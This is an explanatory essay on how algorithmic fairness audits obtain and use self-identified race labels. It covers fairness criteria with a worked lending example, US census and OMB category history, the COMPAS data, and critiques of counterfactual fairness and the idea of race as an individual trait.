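# Racial categories in algorithmic fairness: critiques of self-identified race and ethnicity labels

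## How fairness audits use race labels, and where the categories come from

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions, such as those about loans, job interviews and pretrial release, treat groups of people fairly. Much of this work consists of fairness audits, which compare a system's decisions or errors across groups. To compare racial groups, an auditor needs a race label for each person, which is the race or ethnicity recorded for that person in a dataset. Most auditors prefer labels that people chose for themselves on a form.

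Some sociologists and computer scientists object to how the field handles these labels. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, when it is a product of institutions and of relations between people. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) warn in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that gathering more demographic data can harm the groups an audit is meant to protect. Both objections depend on how auditors use the labels and who chose the categories.

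### What an audit computes

Suppose a lender tests a new scoring model on 2,000 old loans. The lender has a race label for every borrower and already knows who repaid. The model gives each borrower a high or low score, and the lender would approve those with high scores and refuse the rest. The figures are invented.

| | Race label: White | Race label: Black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High score (approve), repaid | 630 | 360 |
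| High score (approve), defaulted | 70 | 40 |
| Low score (refuse), repaid | 120 | 240 |
| Low score (refuse), defaulted | 180 | 360 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The table shows two kinds of error, since the model would refuse some people who repaid and approve some who defaulted. Auditors have several ways to judge whether such a table is fair, and three of them are very common.

**Demographic parity** requires equal approval rates, whatever happened to the loans afterwards. The model approves 700 of the 1,000 White borrowers (70%) and 400 of the 1,000 Black borrowers (40%), so it fails. Benthall (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, a paper with the sociologist Bruce Haynes, sets out the usual notation: A is the protected category, Y is the true outcome and Ŷ is the model's prediction. With 1 for approval, demographic parity means

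P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

**Equality of opportunity** looks only at people who deserved a yes. Among borrowers who repaid, the model approves 630 of 750 in the White column (84%) and 360 of 600 in the Black column (60%). It fails this test as well, because a reliable Black borrower has a 40% chance of a refusal and a reliable White borrower a 16% chance. The condition is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

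**Calibration** requires that a given score mean the same thing in each group. High scorers repaid 90% of the time in both columns (630 of 700, and 360 of 400). Low scorers repaid 40% of the time in both (120 of 300, and 240 of 600). Here the model passes. Writing S for the score, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) for every score s.

A stricter version applies to scores that are probabilities. In each group, for example, nine in ten people with a score of 0.9 should repay.

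The same model is therefore fair or unfair depending on the criterion. The share of reliable borrowers whom the model approves equals the approval rate, times the repayment rate among approved borrowers, divided by the repayment rate of the whole group. For the White column that is 0.70 × 0.90 / 0.75 = 0.84, and for the Black column 0.40 × 0.90 / 0.60 = 0.60. If approved borrowers in both groups keep repaying at 90%, equality of opportunity requires approval rates in the ratio 75 to 60, while demographic parity requires equal approval rates. A lender then cannot satisfy both as long as the two groups repay at different rates overall.

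Researchers have argued at length over which criterion to prefer, but the critics focus on the race label, A, which all the criteria use. The auditor uses this label once, to sort borrowers into groups, and every later calculation relies on that sorting being correct. Moving some borrowers from one group to the other can change the approval rates, the error rates and the underlying repayment rates. Benthall and Haynes complain that fairness researchers pay comparatively little attention to how people get their value of A, or to who decided that the category needed protection and why.

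Under "fairness through unawareness", one proposed definition of fairness, a model is fair if it does not explicitly use protected attributes such as race. But a lender who adopts this rule still needs race labels to check whether it worked, since income, address and other inputs can carry much of the same information. Andrus and Villeneuve report that systems built this way have often turned out to be as discriminatory as the ones they replaced. Almost all other methods are demographic-reliant, meaning they require a label for each person, or at least an estimate of one.

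### Three ways of getting a label

An organization can ask people for their race, have somebody else decide it, or let software guess. Researchers call these self-identification, ascription and inference.

In most datasets, self-identification means self-classification, in which a person picks a category from a fixed list. That category can differ from the person's racial identity, which is how they describe their own race when free to use any words. For example, an American who thinks of herself as Lebanese finds no Middle Eastern box on the census form, and the Census Bureau counts her as White.

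In ascription, an official or a paid data annotator assigns the label, often from a photograph or text. In inference, a statistical model estimates race from data that correlate with it, such as surname and address. Facebook once offered advertisers a version of inference. Benthall and Haynes recount that the company sorted American users by "ethnic affinity" according to the pages and posts they engaged with, and insisted that this was not the same as race. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, then showed that advertisers could use the feature to keep housing ads from Black, Asian and Hispanic users.

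Andrus and Villeneuve compare the three methods on accuracy, completeness, privacy and cost, and no method is best on all four. Self-identification probably produces the most accurate labels, but it leaves the most gaps because many people decline to answer unless they have a reason to. Companies also worry that customers may find the question suspicious. Ascription fills the gaps but is much less accurate, and paying annotators to label a large dataset is expensive. Inference is cheap and works at any scale. It carries the greatest risk of error when used alone, but it is extremely common, partly because the law in many sectors bars companies from asking people their race without barring them from estimating it.

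People prefer self-identification to ascription and inference partly for accuracy and partly out of respect. Those who fill in a form know that the data exist and have some control over them, whereas ascription and inference can happen without their knowledge. The US government has taken a similar view for decades. In its standards for federal data, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB 1997) made respect for "individual dignity" a guiding principle and concluded that agencies should make self-identification as easy as possible, though it accepted that in some systems having an observer identify people is more practical. Auditors whose labels follow the federal list can also compare a company's customers with the population in official statistics.

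Accuracy here, though, is measured against how people identify themselves. That is sensible for many purposes but less obviously right for auditing a system that responds to faces or names, since self-identification is only one of several dimensions of race. Andrus and Villeneuve allow an exception where discrimination is probably based on the race that others perceive. In those cases, they think a small, carefully annotated dataset can serve an auditor well.

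### Who wrote the list

The race categories on most American forms come from the census. For most of the census's history, government enumerators went door to door and recorded people's race instead of relying on self-identification. According to Tian, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Race*, enumerators sometimes judged race by appearance or by acceptance in the local community. The categories also kept changing. The 1790 census separated free White people, "all other free persons" and slaves. "Mulatto", for people of mixed race, appeared in 1850. According to Benthall and Haynes, the 1890 census added "quadroon", and the 1900 census kept only "Negro" among the terms for Black people. "Mulatto" returned in 1910 and 1920, then disappeared for good in 1930. From then on, the census followed the "one drop rule", under which any African ancestry made a person Negro.

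The US census moved to self-reported race in 1960, when households could fill in the form themselves and mail it back. Respondents now chose their own category, but officials still decided which categories were on the form.

Since 1977, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has set the federal categories for race and ethnicity through Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. Federal agencies had new duties to enforce civil rights laws and needed comparable figures. The directive set up four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and treated Hispanic origin separately as an ethnicity, though agencies could also use a combined format with Hispanic as one of five options. It assigned people of mixed origins to the single category that best reflected how their community saw them, so the original federal standard relied partly on observed race (the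 race that other people take someone to be).

OMB's 1997 revision of the directive stated a preference for self-identification, split Pacific Islanders from Asians and let people give more than one race, which census respondents did for the first time in 2000. The number who did so rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau attributes some of the increase to demographic change, but a substantial share to better question design, coding and processing. An auditor who compares "multiracial" customers across those years is therefore partly measuring changes in how race data were collected and processed.

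In the latest revision, from March 2024, OMB (2024) replaced the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin with a single question that allows multiple answers. It moved people of Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) origin from the White category into their own category, and told agencies to collect more detail within each category unless they obtain an exemption. The seven broad categories are now White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, MENA, American Indian (including Alaska Natives) and Pacific Islander (including Native Hawaiians).

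The revision drew on a 2015 Census Bureau test of a combined race and ethnicity question and a Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) category. The Bureau sampled 1.2 million housing units, then re-interviewed about 75,000 cases to learn how people understood the questions and preferred to identify. The main reason for combining the questions was that many Latinos did not identify with any of the listed races and either left the race question blank or chose "Some other race". Most public comments were favorable. Critics worried mainly that Afro-Latinos would select only "Hispanic or Latino" and so not be counted as Black.

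OMB's notice calls the seven categories "sociopolitical constructs" and disavows any attempt to define race biologically or genetically. Critics of algorithmic fairness agree with the federal government on this point. Their disputes are often about what data users do once they lose sight of this disclaimer, even when they seem to be about the nature of race.

### Where the federal standard stands in late 2026

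The 2024 standard is formally in force, as OMB (2025) confirmed in the September 2025 notice that extended agencies' deadlines for complying with it. Agencies now have until September 28, 2029, rather than March 28, 2029, to bring their forms into line. Their plans for doing so were first due in September 2025, then in March 2026, and are now due by March 28, 2027 (OMB, 2026). An OMB official said that the delay gave agencies more time "while we review" (Alabama Public Radio, 2025), so the standard itself may change again.

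Practice lags behind, though some agencies have already switched. In May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped its plan to put the new question on the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest survey, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). A field test for the 2030 census that ended in August used the 2020 questions. For now, most Americans of MENA origin are still classified as White in federal data. Meguerditchian (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, puts the MENA population at between 3.1 and 5.2 million, depending on the method of counting, and says it is unknown whether or when the new categories will arrive.

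In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the decennial census. *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the text of the proposed rule, describes race as an "immaterial" personal characteristic and argues that the count should be "colorblind". The public had submitted 149,928 comments when the comment period closed on November 2, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the plan. The bureau must send Congress its list of census topics by April 1, 2027 and the exact questions a year later. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that other government agencies are starting to remove race questions from their data collections entirely.

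The proposal would not end federal statistics on race. Contreras explains that the bureau could keep asking about race in other surveys and use existing government records for the census. The bureau has not said how it would produce detailed racial counts that way, or whether the records would replace people's own answers. Civil rights advocates object that this would shift some control over how a person's race is recorded from that person to officials. The change could affect even auditors who don't use census data directly, because software that infers race from surname and address usually takes its probabilities from census counts, which have relied on self-classification for more than half a century.

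### The same person under another country's list

Other governments use different categories. The 2021 census form for England and Wales had an "ethnic group" question with 19 boxes under five headings: White, Mixed or Multiple, Asian, Black, and Other. Respondents could tick only one box. Someone with a White parent and a Black Caribbean parent, who could tick both White and Black in the United States, could tick "White and Black Caribbean". The form had no Hispanic category, and it listed Arab under Other.

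A woman whose parents came from Egypt is White under present American practice. She would be Middle Eastern or North African under the 2024 standard, and in London she would probably tick Arab, which falls under Other. An auditor working with broad categories would therefore put her in a different group under each system. A bank that ran the same audit in New York and London would be comparing groups with different membership rules, even where the category names match.

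### The COMPAS labels

Unlike census forms, the best-known dataset in algorithmic fairness has no record of where its race labels came from. It contains scores from COMPAS, a program that rates how likely defendants are to commit another crime. In 2016 Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. They found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received high-risk scores more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, reanalyzed the data and replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well in both groups. The two sides were applying different criteria, much as in the lender's table, where the scores are calibrated but error rates differ between groups.

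COMPAS did not take race as an input, so ProPublica got race labels from the Broward County Sheriff's Office through a public records request. Northpointe and later researchers relied on the same data. The sheriff's office identified defendants as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian or Native American, and listed another 343 cases as "Other". Hanna and colleagues point out that these categories nearly match the census list, except that Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders have no category and Hispanic counts as a race. They suspect that the 1977 directive influenced the categories. This is plausible because the directive's combined format also listed Hispanic alongside the races and had no separate entry for Pacific Islanders.

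It is harder to tell how a particular defendant came to be labeled "Black" or "Hispanic", because police forces record race in different ways. The label may come from the person's own answer, a state file or the judgment of whoever filled in the form. Pamela Oliver, a sociologist who studies incarceration in Wisconsin, told Hanna and colleagues that a person's recorded race can change from one record to another within a single jurisdiction.

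Critics of racial categories often cite COMPAS. It is a fair example of researchers taking labels on trust, since hundreds of papers scrutinized the scores while hardly anyone looked into the race column. But it is poor evidence against self-identified labels, because nobody has established that the labels were self-identified. In correspondence with Hanna and colleagues in August 2019, Larson said that he did not know how the county had recorded race. ProPublica compared defendants by self-classification if they reported their own race, but by observed race if deputies went by appearance, which might even suit a study of criminal justice.

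## The argument that race is not a fixed attribute of a person

Suppose every defendant in the COMPAS data had chosen their own race label, and the sheriff's office had kept perfect records of how. Some critics would still object to the race column. They think a column presents race as a trait that people carry around with them, like height or date of birth, when it is really a position that a society assigns to them. Hanna and colleagues make this their central complaint about fairness research. Pieced together from their work and that of other critics, the argument runs:

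1. Law, custom and institutions made the racial categories.
2. Belonging to a racial category consists partly in how other people and institutions treat a person.
3. A race column in a dataset records belonging as a trait of the individual.
4. The column therefore misdescribes what it records.

The history is solid. The claim about treatment is much more contested, and the conclusion depends on it.

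### How courts and legislatures drew the lines

Citizenship law shows even more plainly than the census how racial categories are made. In 1790 Congress limited naturalization to free white people, and racial restrictions lasted until 1952, so courts had to decide who was white. Benthall and Haynes recount two Supreme Court rulings whose reasons are hard to reconcile. In 1922 the Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, on the ground that he was "clearly of a race which is not Caucasian". In 1923 it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Punjab, accepting that he was Caucasian but holding that he was not white.

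A person's racial or ethnic category can also change when they move to another country. A Latin American of European ancestry who settles in the United States, for example, counts as Hispanic there, perhaps for the first time.

One might reply that people draw the boundaries of nearly every category, including natural ones. The difference between a hurricane and a typhoon is a convention, but the storms are real. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025), which defends causal models of discrimination, mentions a philosopher who takes this view of race, Quayshawn Spencer. He has argued that races are genetic clusters, possibly overlapping, that are useful in population genetics. If Spencer is right, racial categories might follow a natural division no matter how messy their legal history is.

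Findings from population genetics would do little to support the race labels used in a fairness audit, because officials decide which categories appear on American forms. In 2024, for example, the Office of Management and Budget moved people of Middle Eastern and North African origin out of the White category, although their genes had not changed.

### Whether treatment is part of being Black or White

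Mossé and colleagues distinguish two views that are both called social constructionism. On the "thin" view, appearance and ancestry determine a person's race, and society makes those facts matter. On the "thick" view, a person's race also consists of social facts, such as their position in housing and employment.

The court cases are consistent with both the thin and the thick view. A thin constructionist can say that American judges applied a bad and shifting rule about ancestry, and that a person's race is whatever that rule assigns based on their ancestry. Race would still be a trait of the person, even if the rule defining it is silly, so the argument against the race column depends on the thick view.

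Thick constructionists point to people whose ancestry, appearance and social position do not all indicate the same race. The philosopher Charles Mills listed seven criteria for racial identification: bodily appearance, ancestry, the person's awareness of that ancestry, the public's awareness of it, culture, experience and self-identification. Someone with Black ancestry whom everyone takes for White meets some of these criteria for each race. But the example also counts against thick constructionism, because saying that someone "passes" as White usually implies that the person is not White.

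Opponents also object that the thick view includes too much in race, since it seems to imply that White students could change their race by enrolling at a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues answer that something can help make up a person's race without being enough by itself to change it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, offer a better argument for the thick view. They write mainly about sex and extend their conclusions to race. An admissions officer might reject applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but nobody would campaign for a law against it. Such a law would make sense only if earlobes already shaped people's lives, for example if schools steered children with attached earlobes away from mathematics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that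 the groups we worry about in discrimination must be more than collections of people who share a trait.

The earlobe example shows that social practices explain why racial discrimination is a special kind of wrong, but it is less clear that those practices must be part of race itself. Even if a society gave earlobes great importance, having attached earlobes would still be an anatomical trait. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that belonging to the earlobe category would then mean more than having that anatomy.

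Benthall and Haynes cite research by the sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner, who found that Americans' racial classification shifted after events such as going to jail or receiving welfare. Other researchers attribute the shifts to measurement error. Even if the finding holds up, it shows that treatment can cause a change of label, which a thin constructionist can accept. It would not settle whether treatment is part of race. That depends on what the concept should cover, and the answer may depend on what someone wants the concept for.

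### What a column can record

Benthall and Haynes think it is a mistake to treat race labels as "ground truth" about a person, because each label comes from somebody classifying that person at a particular time and place. They recommend that every label in a dataset carry a note of who assigned it, when and under what circumstances.

This advice is good, but it also weakens the case against having a race column in a dataset. An entry that reads "ticked Black on a loan application in March 2026" accurately records what the person did. A column can record a social position, as datasets already do with marital status and citizenship. These statuses exist only because institutions confer them, and people don't mistake them for features of the body.

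Any fault lies in how analysts interpret the race column. Hanna and colleagues write that health researchers who treat race as the cause of a gap between Black and White patients may overlook the social stratification behind it and recommend policies that don't work. So the argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one on the list: a race label records a social position, and people go wrong when they treat it as an inborn trait. In algorithmic fairness, the clearest place to look for that error is in tests that imagine changing a person's race.

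### A loan applicant "identical except for race"

To measure discrimination, researchers commonly ask what would have happened to a nonwhite person if he or she had been white. The National Academies' *Causal Inference and the Assessment of Racial Discrimination* treats this as the question researchers must answer. In 2017 the computer scientist Matt Kusner and colleagues turned this question into a fairness criterion called **counterfactual fairness**, which requires a model to make the same prediction about a person in the real world and in an imagined one where that person's race is different.

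The criterion relies on a structural causal model. As Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, explain, such a model has some background factors, U, that come from outside it, and an equation that computes each remaining variable from its causes. The auditor changes race from a to a′, keeps U as it was, and recalculates everything that depends on race. For an applicant with features x and race a, counterfactual fairness means

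P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other race a′.

In an invented example, a Black woman with $35,000 in savings applies for a loan. The lender's model gives one point for each $1,000 saved, adds 20 points for an address in a neighborhood rated low-risk, and approves anyone with at least 50 points. Her neighborhood does not have that rating, so she scores 35 and is refused. An auditor's causal model implies that, had she been White, she would have inherited another $10,000 and would live in a low-risk neighborhood. To compare her with the same applicant, but White, the auditor must decide which of these differences to include.

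| What changes along with race | Savings | Neighborhood points | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $35,000 | 0 | 35 | Refuse |
| Savings only | $45,000 | 0 | 45 | Refuse |
| Neighborhood only | $35,000 | 20 | 55 | Approve |
| Savings and neighborhood | $45,000 | 20 | 65 | Approve |

An auditor who changes only the race column will find no discrimination, because the lender's model does not take race as an input. Under Kusner and colleagues' criterion, savings and neighborhood change too, and the model is unfair. Other researchers decide for each causal pathway whether the effect of race is discriminatory, and they could find the model fair or unfair.

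Hu and Kohler-Hausmann challenge a more basic assumption, shared by all these auditors, that savings and neighborhood are effects of the applicant's race. They deny that the relation between a social category and the traits associated with it is generally causal.

The argument relies on a distinction between causing something and constituting it. A cause exists separately from its effect and comes before it, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. Constitution has no such order. August does not cause summer in the northern hemisphere, because it is part of summer by definition. The main example is Catholicism. Suppose a researcher's diagram shows being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass. Causal diagrams assume **modularity**, which means that one can alter any mechanism in the diagram without changing the others. The researcher should then be able to have every Catholic attend synagogue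 on Saturdays instead, with Catholicism otherwise unchanged. Individual Catholics often skip Mass, but if the whole Church gave it up, the word "Catholic" would mean something else.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this argument to a standard example in causal inference, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Causal modelers treat choice of department as an effect of sex and then ask whether sex has any direct effect on admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann instead consider the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics to be part of what sex means in our society. They see little reason to ask how admissions would work in a world without that pattern, since the question is whether admissions are discriminatory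 in this one.

The same reasoning complicates the example of the loan applicant. If being Black in the United States consists partly in being subject to certain treatment by lenders and landlords, then her savings and address are not simply effects of her race, and it is unclear who would count as her White counterpart. Suppose a bank refused her grandparents a mortgage because they were Black. An auditor cannot hold that fact constant while changing the family's race to White. The auditor can find a White applicant with $35,000 in savings who lives on the same street, but in a segregated city that applicant may be unusual, and the lender's treatment of them would then be weak evidence of how it treats White people in general.

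Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, concludes that the counterfactual model of discrimination is wrong. She argues that identifying discrimination requires knowing which social meanings and practices make up a racial category and having a moral theory of how people in it ought to be treated.

### Defenses of causal models

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that many researchers try to avoid the problem by defining the effect of race as the effect of perceiving it. Others, such as Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, break race into components and study them one at a time. Mossé and colleagues think the same difficulty arises with perception, since an employer's perception of race is hard to separate from their perception of names and schools.

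Mossé and colleagues propose using two causal models instead of one. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at an object because the object is crimson, or because it is red, and both explanations are correct at their own level of detail. They conflict only if we put "red" and "crimson" in the same diagram, because we can't change one without changing the other. The solution is to put them in separate models and add an alignment, a rule that translates shades into colors. The translation works if intervening before translating gives the same result as intervening after. For example, changing crimson to cyan stops the pecking, and so does changing red to blue.

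Like "red", race would then be a summary of the attributes that make it up, such as ancestry, appearance, schooling and neighborhood. Race would cause a refusal if changing those attributes in a way that amounts to a change of race also changed the decision.

This does show that someone can believe in thick social construction and still use causal models, but the various ways of changing a person's race must have roughly the same effect. That condition is demanding. The loan example fails it if savings and neighborhood are both part of race, because the extra savings leave the refusal in place and the new address reverses it. Mossé and colleagues recognize that replacing "Harvard" with "Howard" on a résumé may have a different effect from replacing "Greg" with "Jamal". They regard it as an open and largely empirical question whether any plausible account of race can meet the condition across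 many settings.

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, gives a stronger defense, because it concedes more to the critics. Both sides had assumed that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. Leavitt drops the assumption. Write yᵢ(z, v) for the response of decision-maker i to a person of race z with other features v. An effect of race is then any difference

yᵢ(1, v) − yᵢ(0, v′),

and v need not equal v′. If the two are equal, this is the familiar comparison of people who differ only in race. At the other extreme is what Leavitt calls the within-race effect, which averages the responses to each race over the features that people of that race tend to have. There are mixtures in between.

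Leavitt's running example is a prosecutor who reads arrest files. A researcher could compare the prosecutor's response to a Black and a White suspect who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The researcher could instead compare a Black suspect arrested in Brownsville with a White suspect arrested on the Upper East Side. Leavitt argues that each comparison yields a genuine causal effect, and that choosing between them requires taking a view on what a racial category is.

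A study's findings about ethnicity can depend on whether it holds other features equal or lets them vary with ethnicity. Leavitt reanalyzed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning in which Hispanic voters evaluated political candidates. The voters showed a detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other features varied with ethnicity, but not when those features were held equal.

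The choice between these two effects matters just as much for the lender with 2,000 old loans, whose model would approve 70% of White borrowers and 40% of Black borrowers. If race is not an input to the model, the all-else-equal effect of race is zero, because two people with the same features always get the same score. The within-race effect, averaged over the actual borrowers in each group, is 40% − 70%, or minus 30 percentage points, which is the demographic parity gap. Part of the long argument over fairness criteria is therefore about how much to count as part of race.

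Leavitt assumes that actual or presumed descent determines who counts as Black or White, whatever their other features, so a researcher can pair either race with any profile. A thick constructionist might object to this assumption. But Leavitt points out that Hu, writing alone in 2023, took appearance and supposed ancestry to mark racial categories, so at least one leading thick constructionist already accepts something close to it.

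Only the moral point in their critique holds up: no calculation can tell an auditor which features to hold equal. The Institute of Medicine, for instance, excludes differences due to clinical need from its definition of racial disparities in health care. An auditor might similarly compare loan applicants with equal savings while letting their neighborhoods differ. Leavitt accepts, as do Mossé and colleagues, that such decisions can rest on views about what justifies unequal treatment. Comparing people who are "identical except for race" does not avoid those views.

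### The charge that fairness methods treat groups as interchangeable

Criteria such as demographic parity do not rely on a causal model, so this dispute does not apply to them. Hanna and colleagues object instead that these criteria treat social groups as interchangeable. The equation for demographic parity is the same if we swap A = 0 and A = 1. A lender who approves 70% of White borrowers and 40% of Black borrowers fails by the same margin as one who does the reverse. Hanna and colleagues argue that this symmetry hides a social hierarchy, and that using it means pursuing sameness between groups without regard for their different histories.

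This criticism seems weak when applied to measurement, because an auditor can see which group the gap favors. It is stronger when a developer uses the equation as a target. The lender could reach demographic parity by cutting the White approval rate to 40%, without approving any more Black borrowers.

*Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) addresses a related problem, the use of the same methods for race, gender, age and disability. Technical papers often introduce a variable A as "the protected attribute (e.g., race or gender)" and never specify which one it is. Wang describes a well-known benchmark for language models that began with 16 real stereotypes, including the idea that women should not work in science and engineering. To enlarge the dataset, its developers combined every stereotype with every group. One resulting sentence says that Asians should not work in science and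 engineering, which is close to the opposite of the usual American stereotype. Another benchmark produced more than 450,000 prompts by combining 26 sentence templates with about 600 demographic groups and a set of descriptive terms.

Other examples concern what counts as harm. One popular test has a language model make decisions ranging from approving a loan to going on a date, and checks all of them for discrimination by age, gender and race. Few people think it wrong to consider age and gender when choosing whom to date. American courts also apply strict scrutiny when the government classifies people by race, but a more lenient standard for gender, so an algorithm that uses gender may be lawful where one that uses race is not.

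Wang acknowledges that the same measure often works well for several kinds of discrimination, as with pay gaps, and that extending it to a neglected group, such as disabled people, can quickly draw attention to their problems. Wang asks only that researchers explain why a method used for one attribute fits another. That request is reasonable, but it has little to do with race labels, because most of these examples would be just as bad if all the labels in the datasets were perfect.

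### Benthall and Haynes's dilemma

If race labels record social positions, recording them is also a social act. The critics take this idea from the sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant, who use the term **racial project** for anything that both interprets racial identities and tries to distribute resources along racial lines. A project is racist if it creates or reproduces domination based on race, and antiracist if it resists such domination. Some projects are neither, and Benthall and Haynes put Facebook's "ethnic affinity" feature in this group, although it let advertisers carry out racist projects of their own. A fairness audit also fits this definition of a racial project, because it sorts people by race to help change who gets loans or jobs.

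Benthall and Haynes believe that racial categories leave designers with a dilemma. Institutions assign people to these categories and then sort them into different neighborhoods, schools and jobs. The unequal outcomes that follow seem to confirm the categories. A designer who ignores race will train a model on those outcomes and continue the cycle. But using race labels to correct the model relies on the same unequal categories and so reifies them, treating something society made as a natural property of people. Benthall and Haynes say that even civil rights law did this, because it used the categories of segregation to ban discrimination. They propose having an algorithm look for segregated groups without using official categories.

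One side of the dilemma has better support than the other. There is good evidence that systems built without race labels can discriminate, but Benthall and Haynes only assert that using the labels reifies race. They also say that ignoring race reifies it, because a model that ignores race still affects racial groups differently. If both choices reify race, a designer needs to know which does so more, and they give no way to tell.

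Hanna and colleagues agree that fairness research has taken racial categories for granted, but they reject the proposal to replace the official categories with newly discovered ones. Race is a social construction that still has power because people and institutions continue to sort one another by it, and replacing the categories would sidestep that fact. They also doubt that people would keep the new categories separate from race. Geneticists have warned for years that genetic ancestry is not race, yet customers of ancestry-testing companies read their results as race anyway. Hanna and colleagues want, in a borrowed phrase, to "denaturalize without dematerializing" race, which means no longer treating it as natural while still recognizing its material effects.

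This reply is partly persuasive. If a lender turns away Black applicants, only comparing them with other applicants will reveal it. But the reply does not show that the box a person ticked on a form is the right way to classify people by race.

### Does counting people by race reify it?

The charge of reification is that official categories become entrenched once governments and companies use them to count people, and that people who see statistics broken down by race come to think of race as natural.

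Counting people by official racial categories has not fixed those categories. Hanna and colleagues note that the 1977 federal standard spread to most large corporations, as well as to schools and nonprofit organizations. But interracial couples pressed institutions to recognize their children as mixed-race, and in 2000 the census began to accept more than one answer. People also do not always adopt the categories they are offered. Wang reports that 97% of those who chose "Some other race" in 2000 were Hispanic, after more than two decades of a federal standard that did not list Hispanic as a race.

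Social categories can also remain strong when the government does not count them. The French census does not record race or religion. Yet in a French study that Leavitt describes, employers were less likely to respond positively to a job applicant of Senegalese origin when the résumé suggested the applicant was Muslim than when it suggested the applicant was Christian.

The most relevant evidence on beliefs comes from medicine. Hanna and colleagues cite scholars who argue that careless use of race in research and drugs marketed to particular races have encouraged people to see differences in disease as biological. This makes the worry plausible, but a medical study that offers race as an explanation for illness is quite different from an audit that reports how a lender treats its customers. Readers of the audit might blame the lender, or they might conclude that Black borrowers are bad risks.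 Neither Hanna and colleagues nor Benthall and Haynes test which reaction is more common.

An experiment could test the claim that reporting results by race reifies it, leading people to see race as natural. Researchers could show people one of three versions of an audit's results: without a racial breakdown, with one, or with one plus a short note on how the race labels came about. They could then ask everyone how natural they think race is. If the claim is right, people who see the breakdown without the note should rate race as more natural than people who see no breakdown. If the ratings don't differ, this objection to race labels is much weaker. If the note cancels the effect, the solution is to say where each label came from, as Benthall and Haynes already recommend for datasets.

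The institutional claim is harder to test. If some American agencies stop asking about race while others continue, researchers could compare what happens to the people they serve. Finding no difference after a few years would be only weak evidence against the claim, because the categories took centuries to develop and could persist long after agencies stop asking about them.

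## What a self-identified race label measures

The box a person ticks on a form records only one of several things that people mean by race. The sociologist Wendy Roth (2016), in *The multiple dimensions of race*, separates racial identity, self-classification, observed race, reflected race, phenotype and ancestry. Roth objects that researchers use the word "race" for all of these, and so compare results from variables that are correlated but distinct.

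### The dimensions of race

Ana Reyes is a fictional woman who moved from Santo Domingo to New York as a child. She has brown skin, a Spanish surname and a slight accent. The table uses Hanna and colleagues' version of Roth's scheme and adds Ana's answers.

| Dimension | How researchers measure it | What they record for Ana | Outcomes it may suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racial identity | An open question | Dominican | Voting, friendships, attitudes, choice of neighborhood |
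| Self-classification | A fixed list on a form | "Some other race" on the 2020 census race question; Hispanic on the 2024 federal list | Population change, births and deaths, rates of disease |
| Observed race, from appearance | An interviewer's first impression | Black | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| Observed race, after interaction | An interviewer's judgment after a conversation | Hispanic | Discrimination in jobs and housing |
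| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Black | Perceived discrimination, how people come to identify themselves |
| Phenotype | Ratings of skin color, hair or facial features | 6 on a ten-point skin-tone scale | Much the same as observed race |

None of these entries is a mistake. Ana thinks of herself as Dominican, but that is not one of the main categories on either list, so her self-classification depends on which form she gets. A security guard who sees her across a shop takes her for Black. A landlord who has read her surname and heard her speak takes her for Hispanic. Ana has learned from long experience to expect the guard's reaction, so she gives "Black" as her reflected race. The skin-tone rating places her on a scale, not in a racial group. Hanna and colleagues leave Roth's sixth dimension, ancestry, out of their table, in line with their objection to equating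 genetic ancestry with race.

Researchers often treat self-classification as a stand-in for identity. Laster Pirtle and Brown, who use an earlier typology of Roth's, call the answer to a survey question an "expressed" racial identification and describe it as a proxy for identity. It is a good proxy for many people, such as someone who thinks of herself as Black and finds a box marked "Black". It is a worse one for Ana and anyone else whose own word for themselves is not on the list.

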